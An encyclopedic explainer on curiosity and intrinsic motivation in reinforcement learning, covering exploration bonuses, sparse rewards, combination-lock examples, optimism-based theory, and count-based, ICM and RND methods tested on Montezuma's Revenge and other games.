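# Curiosity and intrinsic motivation in learning agents: does competence require them?

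## What is curiosity in a machine that learns from reward?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number that scores how well things are going. Nobody shows the program the right action. It has to find good actions before it can learn to repeat them, so it matters a great deal how it comes to try new ones. Since about 1990, some researchers have dealt with this by giving the program a second kind of reward for meeting something new or for learning something, which they describe with the terms "curiosity" and "intrinsic motivation", borrowed from psychology. People disagree about whether a capable program needs curiosity, partly because they use the word for several different things.

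### Learning from reward

The learner is called the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each time step, the agent observes a state (the information it has about its current situation), takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy. The agent is only the part of an animal or robot that learns from reward, and Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, warns against picturing it as the whole animal or robot. The part that computes the reward may be inside the same body.

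For example, a delivery robot might start every run in a hallway with two doors. The left door leads to a mail room, where the robot drops off a letter for a reward of 1 and the run ends. The right door leads to a storeroom, then a corridor, then a workshop, where the robot delivers a parcel for a reward of 10 and the run ends. The storeroom and the corridor give no reward, and if the robot turns back in either one, the run ends with no reward. The places are the states, and the actions are going through a door and turning back.

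The agent's objective is to maximise its expected return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts. At γ = 0.9, the left door is worth 1 and the right door, if the robot goes all the way to the workshop, is worth 0 + 0.9·0 + 0.81·10 = 8.1, so the best policy is to go right. At γ = 0.3, the workshop would be worth 0.9 from the hallway, and the best policy would be to deliver letters.

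The robot starts with no information about any of this. Many algorithms estimate the return from each action in each state. One of them, Q-learning, moves its estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best action available next. Suppose all the estimates begin at zero and the robot happens to go left on its first run. The estimate for the left door rises while the estimate for the right door stays at zero, so a robot that always takes the action with the higher estimate will keep delivering letters forever.

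This is the trade-off between exploiting (taking the action that looks best so far) and exploring (trying another in case it is better). A crude remedy is to make the agent act at random some of the time. If the robot picks its door at random on one run in ten, it goes right on one run in twenty. It then has to get through the storeroom and the corridor, with an even chance of turning back in each because it has no reason yet to prefer going on. It therefore reaches the workshop about once in 80 runs. That is manageable here, but each additional empty room would halve the chance, which is why rare rewards are hard to learn from.

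### Adding a reward for exploring

A designer who does not want to wait for luck can change what the robot receives. Extrinsic reward is the signal that scores the task the designer wants done, here the 1 for a letter and the 10 for a parcel. Intrinsic reward is a signal computed from the agent's own experience, such as how new an observation is, and the agent receives it whatever the task. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the condition strictly: the computation may use only what the agent observes during its lifetime, and no hidden facts about the environment. The usual practice is to add the two:

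r = r_ext + β·r_int

The weight β ≥ 0 sets how much the intrinsic reward counts. An exploration bonus is an intrinsic reward added this way to make the agent try what it does not know.

For the robot, let r_int be 1/n on the nth visit to a place, and let β be 5. Assume that each estimate just copies the latest result. After ten runs to the mail room, the estimate for the left door is 1 + 5/10 = 1.5. Then the robot picks the right door at random for the first time and immediately gets a bonus of 5 for reaching the storeroom. The right door now has the higher estimate, so the robot chooses it on the next run. The first visits to the corridor and the workshop each add another 5, on top of the 10 for the parcel. The bonuses shrink towards zero as the visits mount up, and if the robot keeps trying both doors, the estimates settle near 1 and 8.1. The bonus changes which experiences the robot gathers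 early on, but not which policy is best in the end.

That result depends on the bonus shrinking. Suppose a side room off the storeroom gave a steady bonus of 20 and ended the run. From the hallway it would be worth 0.9·20 = 18, against 8.1 for the workshop, and a robot that maximised the sum would stop delivering parcels. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the general point that an intrinsic reward changes the problem the agent is solving, and that a lasting one may pull the policy away from the best solution. One precaution is to let the weight β decay over time, but designers typically fix it and tune it by hand, according to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), although the right balance may differ between tasks and stages of training.

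Methods differ mainly in how they define r_int, as *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) observes. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, sorts the definitions into two families. The agent receives knowledge-based rewards, or "artificial curiosity", for learning about its environment, and competence-based rewards for reaching new goals or mastering new skills.

The word "intrinsic" misleadingly suggests a reward that comes from inside the agent. All of an animal's reward signals arise inside its body, including those for food, and curiosity usually needs an object outside it. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that no hard and fast feature separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward, and Barto likewise sees a continuum. For artificial agents, a workable distinction is to call a reward extrinsic if it measures performance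 on the designer's task and intrinsic if it doesn't. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws roughly the same line.

### Where the idea came from

The term "intrinsic motivation" goes back to a 1950 paper by the psychologist Harry Harlow on rhesus monkeys that worked for hours at complicated mechanical puzzles without food or any other reward. Theories that traced all motivation to needs such as hunger could not easily explain this, and Harlow argued that the monkeys had a drive to manipulate things.

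By 1976, Douglas Lenat's AM system was using a built-in measure of what is interesting to direct its search. The reward-based work descends from a later proposal, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991), which defined curiosity as the desire to improve a world model, a learned predictor of what follows from the agent's actions. Schmidhuber objected that earlier systems trained their world models by makeshift methods such as random search, and so spent time on parts of the world where the model already predicted well or was unlikely to improve.

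Schmidhuber's first scheme, which he dates to 1990 (Schmidhuber, 2010), rewarded the controller (the part that chooses actions) whenever the model's prediction was wrong. As the model got better at predicting a situation, the rewards dwindled and the controller became "bored", in his word, and moved on. But in an unpredictable environment the model keeps making errors, so the controller keeps getting rewarded even though the model learns nothing.

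The 1991 system pays for improvement instead. Alongside the world model it has a second module, which learns to estimate how reliable the model's predictions are in each situation. At every step the controller acts, the model predicts what will follow and corrects itself on what does follow, and the second module revises its estimate. The change in estimated reliability then goes into the reward:

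r(t) = r_ext(t) + Δc(t)

Here Δc(t) is that change, and the total is the sum given earlier with a weight of 1. Q-learning treats this total like any other reward, and this part of the proposal lasted. Barto traces all the later approaches to the same idea, that curiosity needs only another source of reward, not its own learning machinery.

Schmidhuber reported a test in an artificial world of 100 states that responded to the agent partly at random and partly by fixed rules. The error of the agent's world model on the rule-governed part fell up to ten times faster than under random search, because the agent soon concentrated on states where the model could still improve. This is modest evidence, since the test used one toy world and a weak competitor, and measured the accuracy of the world model rather than success at a task. The tenfold figure is also the best case.

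A later experiment did include a task. Singh, Barto and Chentanez (2004), in an earlier paper also titled *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, built a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turn music on and off, and a toy monkey. The agent earned extrinsic reward only when the monkey cried out, which took a sequence of 14 actions. It also earned intrinsic reward for changes in light or sound, in proportion to how badly it had predicted them, and it stored a reusable skill for bringing each change about. As its predictions improved, the intrinsic reward shrank and the agent moved on to harder things. Over 100 repetitions, an agent with both rewards learned to make the monkey cry out much more easily than one with the extrinsic reward alone. But the designers had chosen in advance to reward changes in light and sound, and producing those changes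 was also part of making the monkey cry out. The result shows that a well-chosen intrinsic reward can help a great deal, but it is weaker evidence about an agent whose designer does not know which events will matter.

Barto and Schmidhuber also disagree about what such a reward is for. Schmidhuber thinks it should improve the agent's world model, from which control follows. Barto thinks that prediction is useful only when it helps control, and that the reward should therefore favour broad skills. He grants that the issue is unresolved.

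### Three senses of curiosity

Psychologists call behaviour intrinsically motivated when it is done for its own sake. Applied to a machine, that phrase conflates things that can occur separately.

Curious behaviour is acting to find things out, whatever the motive. An intrinsic reward is a number used in training that the designer hopes will produce such behaviour. A final value is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An agent with curiosity as a final value would keep seeking discoveries even if they never led to anything else.

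The delivery robot can show the behaviour without either of the others. Suppose its new job involves two workshops, each one step away through a different door, and the parcel is equally likely to belong to either. The right delivery earns a reward of 10, and a wrong one earns nothing and ends the run. A notice board, also one step away, names the right workshop, and both doors are one step from the board. If the robot guesses, its expected return is 0.5·10 = 5. If it reads the board first, it delivers one step later but without error, for a return of 0.9·10 = 9. A robot that maximises only extrinsic reward will therefore read the board. It receives no bonus for reading, and it doesn't value reading for its own sake either. If the address were printed on the parcel, the robot would skip the board, because going straight to the door would earn the full 10.

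An agent trained with the visit bonus can also end up without curiosity. The robot in the first building learned its way to the workshop with the help of this bonus. Once training is over, the designer switches the bonus off and freezes the policy. The robot now turns right on every run and investigates nothing. A different agent might still seek novelty after training, but the reward formula alone wouldn't show this. The learning algorithm uses the reward to adjust the policy, and what the finished agent pursues may or may not match that reward.

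Arguments about curiosity in very advanced AI concern curiosity as a final value. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the If Anyone Builds It site that supplements a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, disputes the claim that sufficiently intelligent AIs would inevitably value novelty and variety. Someone could fully accept this position and still expect such systems to investigate their surroundings very thoroughly, as the robot does with its notice board.

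### Three questions about need

So "does competence require curiosity?" has to be asked three times over.

The experiments of 1991 and 2004 test only whether an agent needs an exploration reward while it trains. They compare an agent that has this reward with one that lacks it, but it is often more interesting to compare the reward with another source of experience. For example, if someone had steered the robot to the workshop a few times, its estimates would have risen without an exploration reward.

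Whether an agent needs to behave curiously once it is at work depends on how much it still has to find out. In a fixed building with a handful of rooms, the trained robot has nothing left to learn, and looking around would only delay the parcel. If the delivery address changes every morning, the robot has to check the board or guess. An open world, meaning an environment too large or too changeable to learn completely, is more like the second case.

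Even if the answer to both of the other questions were yes, it would remain open whether an agent must value discovery for itself. The robot at the notice board seeks information only for the sake of the parcel, and it loses nothing by this because it can work out in advance what the information is worth. The question is harder for an agent that cannot do so, because a discovery will be useful further ahead than it can plan, or in tasks that nobody has set yet.

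## Why do agents fail when rewards are rare?

The delivery robot had to cross only two empty rooms to reach the workshop, and by luck alone it got there about once in 80 runs. Its task is a small example of sparse reward, meaning extrinsic reward that arrives only after a long sequence of right actions. As the sequence gets longer, reaching the reward by luck becomes too unlikely to rely on, and the usual learning algorithms have no other way to find it.

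Suppose the mail room is closed, so that the parcel is the only reward, and the robot turns back in the storeroom. Q-learning moves its estimate for turning back towards the reward received, which is 0, so the estimate stays at its starting value of 0. The estimate for the right door doesn't change either, because entering the storeroom gave no reward and every estimate for what to do there is still 0. As *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) points out for a similar task, an algorithm that starts with all its estimates at zero changes none of them until some run reaches the reward. After a thousand failed runs, the robot still picks its actions at random because its estimates haven't changed.

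### The combination lock

Theorists study this failure with an example called the combination lock. The agent must get through n positions, each with two buttons. The right button moves it to the next position, and the wrong one sends it back to the start and ends the attempt. The agent doesn't know in advance which button is right at any position, and its only reward comes from pressing the right button at the last one.

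An agent that presses at random has an even chance at each position, so

P(success in one attempt) = (1/2)ⁿ = 2⁻ⁿ

and it needs 2ⁿ attempts on average. For n = 10 that is 1,024 attempts, and for n = 20 it is 1,048,576. Most attempts end quickly, after about two presses on average, but that still makes some two million presses to open the longer lock once. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, ran a standard learning algorithm on an equivalent puzzle, in which a wrong step takes the agent off a cliff, and found that its learning time did grow exponentially with the number of steps.

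The lock becomes easy if the agent records which button sent it back at each position and never presses that button there again. Each position can then cause at most one failed attempt. The agent opens a lock with 20 positions on its 11th attempt on average and by its 21st at the latest, which takes at most 230 presses. The lock has only 40 pairs of position and button to test, and an agent that presses buttons at random takes so long because it keeps testing the same few pairs again.

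Q-learning's estimates don't record which buttons the agent has tried. A button that has just sent the agent back has the same estimate, 0, as one the agent has never pressed, so the agent has no reason to prefer the untried one. A penalty for wrong presses would fix this, since the estimate for the wrong button would drop below zero and the agent would choose the other one next time.

### Why occasional random actions are not enough

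The standard way to act at random some of the time is called ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy). The agent takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε, and picks any action at random with probability ε. Before the first reward, all the estimates in the lock are tied. If the agent breaks ties at random, every press is a coin toss whatever the value of ε, and the expected wait is still 2ⁿ attempts.

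The odds can be far worse if the agent has accidental preferences, as a neural network with random initial settings does. If ε is 0.1 and the agent happens to prefer the wrong button at 10 of the 20 positions, it presses the right button with probability 0.05 at those ten and 0.95 at the others. Its chance of opening the lock in one attempt is then 0.05¹⁰ · 0.95¹⁰, or about one in 17 trillion.

An agent that updates one estimate per press learns from its first success only that the last button was good. It must reach the end of the lock by luck again before its estimate for the second-to-last button can rise, and so on back to the start. This roughly doubles the total wait, unless the agent stores its experience and learns from it repeatedly.

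Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) call ε-greedy and similar methods "dithering" in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*. They object that a dithering agent keeps trying actions it already has good evidence against, because it picks its random actions without regard to how uncertain its estimates are.

Trying an action only when the agent expects reward or information from it is an improvement but not enough, as Osband and colleagues show with another example. A boat starts in the top left corner of a grid with N rows and N columns. At every step it moves down one row and either left or right, and in each cell the agent has to learn which of two buttons moves it left and which moves it right. The bottom right corner, which the boat reaches only by going right every time, contains a chest. The chest holds either treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1, with equal probability, and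 each move to the right on the way there gives a reward of −0.01/N.

An agent that maximises expected reward given what it knows never makes the trip, because the chest is worth 0 on average and the moves carry a penalty. A dithering agent needs about 2ᴺ episodes (complete runs), which is about a quadrillion for N = 50. An agent that values information only one step ahead gets stuck in the first cell. Once it has learned which button goes right, pressing that button again brings a penalty and teaches it nothing new, so it stops.

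This agent lacks deep exploration, which means choosing actions partly for what they will let the agent find out later. A deep explorer will accept a small loss to travel through cells it already understands because there is something to learn at the far end. In the boat example, such an agent can learn the best policy within N episodes.

Deep exploration also requires sticking to a plan. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) tested several neural-network agents on chains of increasing length. Only the bootstrapped agent, which keeps several estimates of the return and follows one of them for a whole episode, succeeded on long chains. A variant that used the same network but switched estimates at every step failed, presumably because it kept changing course before reaching the end. These were toy problems, and each agent had only three training runs per chain length, but the result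 fits the theory well.

### What theory guarantees

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) gave the first general proof that an agent can do much better than luck. "Polynomial" means that the number of steps needed grows like a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³, while random play can need 2ⁿ. Their algorithm explicitly decides when to explore and when to exploit. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) found a simpler algorithm, *R-max*, that never makes this decision.

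R-max keeps a model of the environment and always follows the best plan according to that model. In its initial model, every action in every state gives the highest possible reward, R_max, and leads to an imaginary state that gives R_max forever. The agent therefore heads for the actions it has tried least. Once it has tried an action in a state often enough, it replaces these initial values with what it has observed there and makes a new plan. In the lock, ordinary planning produces deep exploration, because an agent that knows the way to the fifth position will walk straight there to press the untried buttons, which give R_max in its model.

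The proof uses the fact that, over any sufficiently long stretch, the agent either earns close to the best possible reward or has a good chance of learning about an action it doesn't yet know. Because the number of unknown actions is limited, the agent cannot keep earning much less than the best possible reward for long.

Brafman and Tennenholtz describe their result as a justification for optimism under uncertainty, a rule of thumb that others had used for years without proof. UCB-VI, a later algorithm that Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, analyse, applies the same principle more gently:

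Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] + b(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the optimistic value of action a in state s, capped at the largest possible return. E[V(s′)] is the expected value of the next state, estimated from how often the agent has seen each outcome. The bonus b(s, a) allows for the error in that estimate, and it shrinks as the agent tries the action more often. The agent computes these values backwards from the last step, so a large bonus at the end of a corridor raises the value of going through the door at its entrance.

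In posterior sampling, the agent starts with a probability distribution over possible environments and updates it on what it observes. Before each episode it draws one environment at random from this distribution, rather than optimistically assuming the best plausible one, and acts as though it were real. In the boat example, the agent draws "treasure" half the time and sails for the chest on those episodes, so it can expect to learn the best policy within 2N episodes. Osband and colleagues prove a bound for a method of this kind, but it holds only on average over environments drawn from an assumed distribution.

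These guarantees have conditions, some of them demanding. The agent must have a finite list of states and always recognise which one it is in. Brafman and Tennenholtz also assume that it knows R_max in advance, though they believe they could drop this assumption. Their bound grows with the time a good policy needs to approach its long-run average reward. They add that the result is mainly of interest where the agent can reach any state from any other. If one wrong action in an unfamiliar state does permanent damage, no algorithm can identify that action in advance.

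A record of past attempts helps much less when the agent can't recognise which state it is in. If a lock accepts all 20 presses before it opens or resets, as real combination locks do, the agent can no longer tell where it went wrong. Even a perfect record then only saves it from trying the same code twice, and it needs about 524,000 attempts on average.

A number that grows polynomially can also be very large. With 20 states, a time horizon of 20 steps, a maximum reward of 1 and a permitted error of 0.1, the formula in R-max requires (4·20·20/0.1)³, or about 4 trillion, trials of an action before the agent treats it as known. The number is this large because the proof has to allow for chance and the worst case, whereas one trial is enough in the lock. The number of states is also a problem in practice. Osband and colleagues think that algorithms which treat every state separately have taught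 researchers a great deal but have little practical use, because most real problems have far too many states to list.

Within these limits, the theorems show that an agent needs directed exploration, meaning exploration that depends on what it has already tried. Foster and Rakhlin note that an algorithm that doesn't adapt in this way has to guess the whole combination at once. The proofs don't require a preference for novelty. The R-max agent pursues only the task's reward and goes to unfamiliar places because it overestimates the reward there. The formulas for optimism and curiosity do look alike. The b(s, a) term in UCB-VI works like an exploration bonus, and Brafman and Tennenholtz count Schmidhuber's 1991 curiosity system among the earlier uses of optimism. Posterior sampling shows more clearly that a preference for novelty isn't required, because it explores deeply without a bonus.

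### Montezuma's Revenge

Many tasks are unlike the lock. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) identifies properties of an environment that make purely random exploration efficient, and links them to standard benchmarks. Foster and Rakhlin consider it unclear how much deliberate exploration matters in practice, and in which domains. The best-known case where it did matter is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari 2600 game.

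In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player guides a small figure through a pyramid of rooms, collecting keys to open doors and avoiding traps. The first points come from a key in the first room. To reach it, the player has to climb down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull, and climb up a third ladder. Walking off a platform or touching the skull is fatal, as *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes. A learning agent typically chooses among 18 joystick actions every four frames, or 15 times a second. Salimans and Chen report that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

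After getting the key, the player has to carry it back almost to the starting point, where it opens one of two doors. Finishing the first level takes three of the four keys and visits to at least 15 of the 24 rooms, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), and the player must save two of the keys until the third-to-last room.

In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published the deep Q-network, or DQN, which uses a neural network to learn Q-learning's estimates from the screen image. It explored using the ε-greedy method and did very well on many games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) lists its scores, including 401 on Breakout, where a human tester scored 32. On Montezuma's Revenge, the human scored 4,367 and DQN scored 0, the same as random play. When the testers started it from positions that a human player had reached,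 DQN averaged 50 points, compared with 25 for random play and 4,182 for the human.

Breakout suits ε-greedy because random play scores 1.7 points a game, which gives the agent something to reinforce from the start. In Montezuma's Revenge, it had almost no reward to reinforce. At the rate Salimans and Chen give, a purely random player would have found the key about 100 times in the 50 million decisions of training. DQN probably found it less often, because ε usually fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million decisions, and the agent then mostly followed value estimates that reflected little or no reward.

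Better learning algorithms did not help on Montezuma's Revenge, a game where rewards are rare. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) compares DQN with four improved versions. The best of them scored 375,080 on Asterix, up from 4,359 for DQN, but all five scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge. The improvements helped the agent learn more from the rewards it received, and in Montezuma's Revenge it received hardly any. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* reports that A3C, a different kind of algorithm, also scored 0 on the game after more than 200 million frames, and that its learned actions tended to kill the character almost at once.

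The human scores come from prior knowledge rather than better random search. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) observes that a person who sees a ladder already knows to press up or down, while the agent has to discover this by trial and error. An exploration bonus can also get an agent past the first room. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), a DQN agent without a bonus had seen two rooms after 50 million frames, while an agent with one had seen 15.

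## How do rewards for novelty and surprise work?

The bonus that took a DQN agent from two rooms to 15 in Montezuma's Revenge is a version of the simplest novelty reward. Like the delivery robot's bonus, this reward shrinks with every further visit to a state:

r_int(s) = β/√N(s)

N(s) is the number of visits to state s so far, and β sets the size of the bonus. The first visit gives β, the 100th gives β/10, and the 10,000th gives β/100.

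The bonus uses a square root because an average over N observations has a typical error proportional to 1/√N, so the bonus shrinks at the same rate as the agent's uncertainty. The delivery robot's bonus of 1/n shrinks faster, to a hundredth of its first value by the 100th visit. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* cites a 2009 proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus shrinking that fast can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent may explore too little.

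### Counting images that never repeat

Visit counts are useful only if the agent returns to the same states. In a video game, each screen image is a state, so a skull rolling a few pixels creates a new one. Almost every image is therefore new and earns the full bonus, whether it shows the starting platform or a room the agent has never entered.

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration* gets around this with a density model, a program that learns from past images how probable any given image is. It can give a fairly high probability to a new image that resembles many it has seen. The paper's model was simple and fast, and worked on greyscale screens shrunk to 42 by 42 pixels.

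To turn a probability into a count, the method looks at how much the probability changes when the model trains on the same image once more. Let ρ be the probability of the image before that extra sighting and ρ′ the probability after it. If the model were simply counting, with N̂ sightings of this image among n̂ images in total, then

ρ = N̂/n̂  and  ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

The first equation gives N̂ = ρn̂. Putting this into the second gives ρ′(n̂ + 1) = ρn̂ + 1, so n̂ = (1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ), and therefore

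N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

The pseudo-count estimates how often a model has seen an image from how much one more sighting raises the probability the model assigns to it. Suppose that probability is 0.02 (a real screen's would be far lower). If one more sighting raises it to 0.03, the pseudo-count is 0.02·0.97/0.01, or about 2, so the image is nearly new to the model. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196, because the extra sighting barely changed the model.

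The formula requires that training the model on an image never lowers the probability the model assigns to that image. Otherwise, the pseudo-count comes out negative. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which tried a stronger image model based on a neural network, adds that the model's learning rate has to fall over time, as the weight of each new value does in an ordinary average.

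In a test on Freeway, a game in which the player steers a chicken across a busy road, the pseudo-count was almost zero the first time the chicken reached the far side. By the end of the test, the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the far side 1,285 times, and the pseudo-counts had kept the two in the right order throughout. They were only a fraction of the true counts, but a bonus mainly needs to rank situations by how familiar they are.

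The bonus for Atari games was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a new screen and about 0.004 for one with a pseudo-count (N̂) of 196. In Montezuma's Revenge, where DQN had scored 0, one of the five runs was consistently scoring 6,600 points by 100 million frames. The bonus also helped A3C, but less. A3C failed to beat random play by at least 50% in 15 of 60 games without the bonus and in 10 with it.

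### Predicting what the agent's actions do

Other bonuses reward surprise, measured as the error in the agent's prediction of what it observes next. Schmidhuber's 1990 scheme did this. When the observations are images, the designer has to decide what the model should predict.

Predicting every pixel is a poor choice. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It can never predict where each leaf will be, so it keeps earning reward for watching them, although the leaves don't affect it at all. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module, or ICM, instead predicts a summary of the image that leaves out whatever has nothing to do with the agent's actions. It works in four steps:

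1. An encoder network turns the image before an action, s, and the image after it, s′, into two lists of 288 numbers, φ(s) and φ(s′). These numbers are the features.
2. An inverse model takes both lists and guesses which action the agent took. Its mistakes train the encoder.
3. A forward model takes φ(s) and the action, and predicts φ(s′).
4. The agent receives the forward model's squared error as its intrinsic reward:

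r_int = (η/2)·‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ̂(s′) is the prediction and η sets the scale. Leaves don't help the inverse model infer the action, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent them, and the agent gets no reward for watching them.

The main test used a maze of nine rooms in VizDoom, a research version of the 3-D game Doom. The agent earned 1 for finding a vest and nothing otherwise, and each episode ended after 2,100 steps. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest by the best route, A3C without a bonus never learned to find it, while A3C with ICM found it every time. From 350 steps away, only the ICM agent succeeded, in two of three training runs. Pathak and colleagues also tried random numbers as the bonus, and no agent trained that way reached the vest. The gain therefore came from what the bonus measured, though three training runs per agent is a small sample.

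When white noise replaced 40% of the agent's view, the ICM agent still got a perfect score from the nearer starting point, while a version that predicted pixels did much worse than it had without the noise. This supports the idea behind ICM's features, but only for noise the agent cannot influence.

### Predicting a random network

When the agent's own actions have random results, ICM has the same fault as Schmidhuber's 1990 scheme, which kept rewarding errors the model couldn't learn to avoid. Researchers call this attraction to unlearnable randomness the noisy-TV problem, after the example of a television showing static.

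Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, avoid the problem by setting the agent's model a task with no randomness in it. Random Network Distillation, or RND, uses two neural networks. The target network gets random settings at the start and never changes. It turns each image into a list of numbers that mean nothing in particular but are always the same for the same image. The predictor network trains on the images the agent sees, learning to reproduce the target's output. The bonus is the predictor's error on the new image:

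r_int = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

Here f is the target and f̂ is the predictor. Neural networks tend to make smaller errors on inputs like those they were trained on, so the error is high for new kinds of image and falls as they become familiar. Although RND measures a prediction error, it works more like a count than like ICM, since neither of its networks predicts what will happen next.

Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too few similar examples, randomness in the answer, a model that lacks the information or capacity to get the answer right, and training that fails to find the best model. Only the first is a good reason to explore. RND removes the second and third, because the target's output depends only on the image and the predictor can represent it. Static could still distract the agent, since each frame is a new image, until the predictor had trained on enough static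 to predict the target's output for new frames.

The bonus would vanish everywhere if the predictor learned to copy the target on every possible image. In a test of whether this happens, predictors were trained mostly on handwritten zeros, plus varying numbers of examples of another digit. The error on unseen examples of that digit fell only as the digit's share of the training data grew, so the predictor had not learned to copy the target on every image.

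They also changed how the agent adds up its rewards. The task return stops when the game is over, but the intrinsic return carries on into the next game. If the intrinsic return stopped too, the agent would treat failing a risky jump towards an unseen room as the end of all future discoveries, and might avoid the jump. The task return has to stop because the agent could otherwise collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever.

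The table shows average final scores on six Atari games where rewards are rare. The agents used PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with no bonus, a bonus for a forward model's prediction errors, or an RND bonus.

| Game | No bonus | Forward-model error | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
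| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, rewarding forward-model error was worse than giving no bonus. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, a standard precaution against memorised solutions. An agent at the edge of a room therefore couldn't predict whether its next step would take it into the next room, and it ended up moving back and forth between the two.

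RND beat the average human on Montezuma's Revenge, which no earlier method had done without demonstrations or access to the game's internal memory. One long run visited all 24 rooms of the first level and scored 17,500. But the main experiments each used about 2 billion frames, or more than a year of continuous play. An agent without a bonus also reached about 2,500 points, so the gap between 0 and 6,600 in the earlier work was partly due to weak learning algorithms. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) supports the same conclusion. It added several bonuses to one stronger agent, an improved DQN, and the old pseudo-count matched the newer bonuses at about 5,000 points after 200 million frames. However, this test left out other techniques that were important to RND's published score.

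Burda and colleagues conclude that their bonus, RND, handles local exploration, such as deciding whether to touch an object, but not decisions that must be coordinated over a long time. RND gave the agent too little incentive to save two keys for the end of the first level, because using them earlier brings an immediate reward. The agent saved them only rarely, by accident. Later systems such as Go-Explore and Agent57 scored much higher.

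### Curiosity as the only reward

In all the Atari comparisons above, the agents also received the game's score. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on forward-model error alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robots and two mazes. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays alive is enough to produce a high score.

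"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" compared four kinds of features for the forward model to predict. Raw pixels worked badly in every environment. Agents using features from an inverse model, as in ICM, scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents using features from a fixed random network did so in 70%. Inverse-model features may leave out important things that the agent cannot immediately affect, but they transferred to new levels of Mario better than random features did.

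These agents failed to beat even random play in at least a quarter of the games, but in some games they scored about as well as agents trained on the score itself. In Mario, an earlier ICM agent had covered about 30% of the first level. An agent with far more training and 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel discovered 11 levels and defeated bosses. When the same kind of agent controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies eventually grew so long that the game's emulator malfunctioned.

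These games suit a surprise-seeking agent because losing sends it back to the beginning, which it has seen many times and predicts well, so it has to stay alive to keep earning intrinsic reward. In Breakout, hitting more bricks leaves more complicated patterns, so the agent scores points while looking for something it can't yet predict. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers deliberately lead players from one new thing to the next, so that in many games seeking novelty also scores points. In games where it doesn't, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the agent could do worse than random play.

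The result therefore depends partly on how the games were designed. It shows that curiosity can replace a task reward in environments that people built to reward progress with new sights, but it gives less reason to expect the same in a warehouse, where the best policy may be to do the same thing every day.

In the maze experiments, the agent started in one room and earned a reward only for reaching the room furthest away. Without a surprise bonus it never found the goal, and with one it usually learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both inverse-model and random features, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training. ICM's defence against white noise doesn't work here, because the agent's own action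 changes the picture.

An agent could avoid the television if its bonus distinguished randomness from what the agent has yet to learn. Bonuses based on information gain reward an observation according to how much it reduces the agent's uncertainty about how the world works. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that these bonuses fall to zero once the agent knows its environment well enough.

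### When the bonus lasts too long

A bonus may also last for reasons other than unlearnable noise. Once the RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often began jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues call this "dancing with skulls". They suggest that the predictor's error stays high because such dangerous moments are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience.

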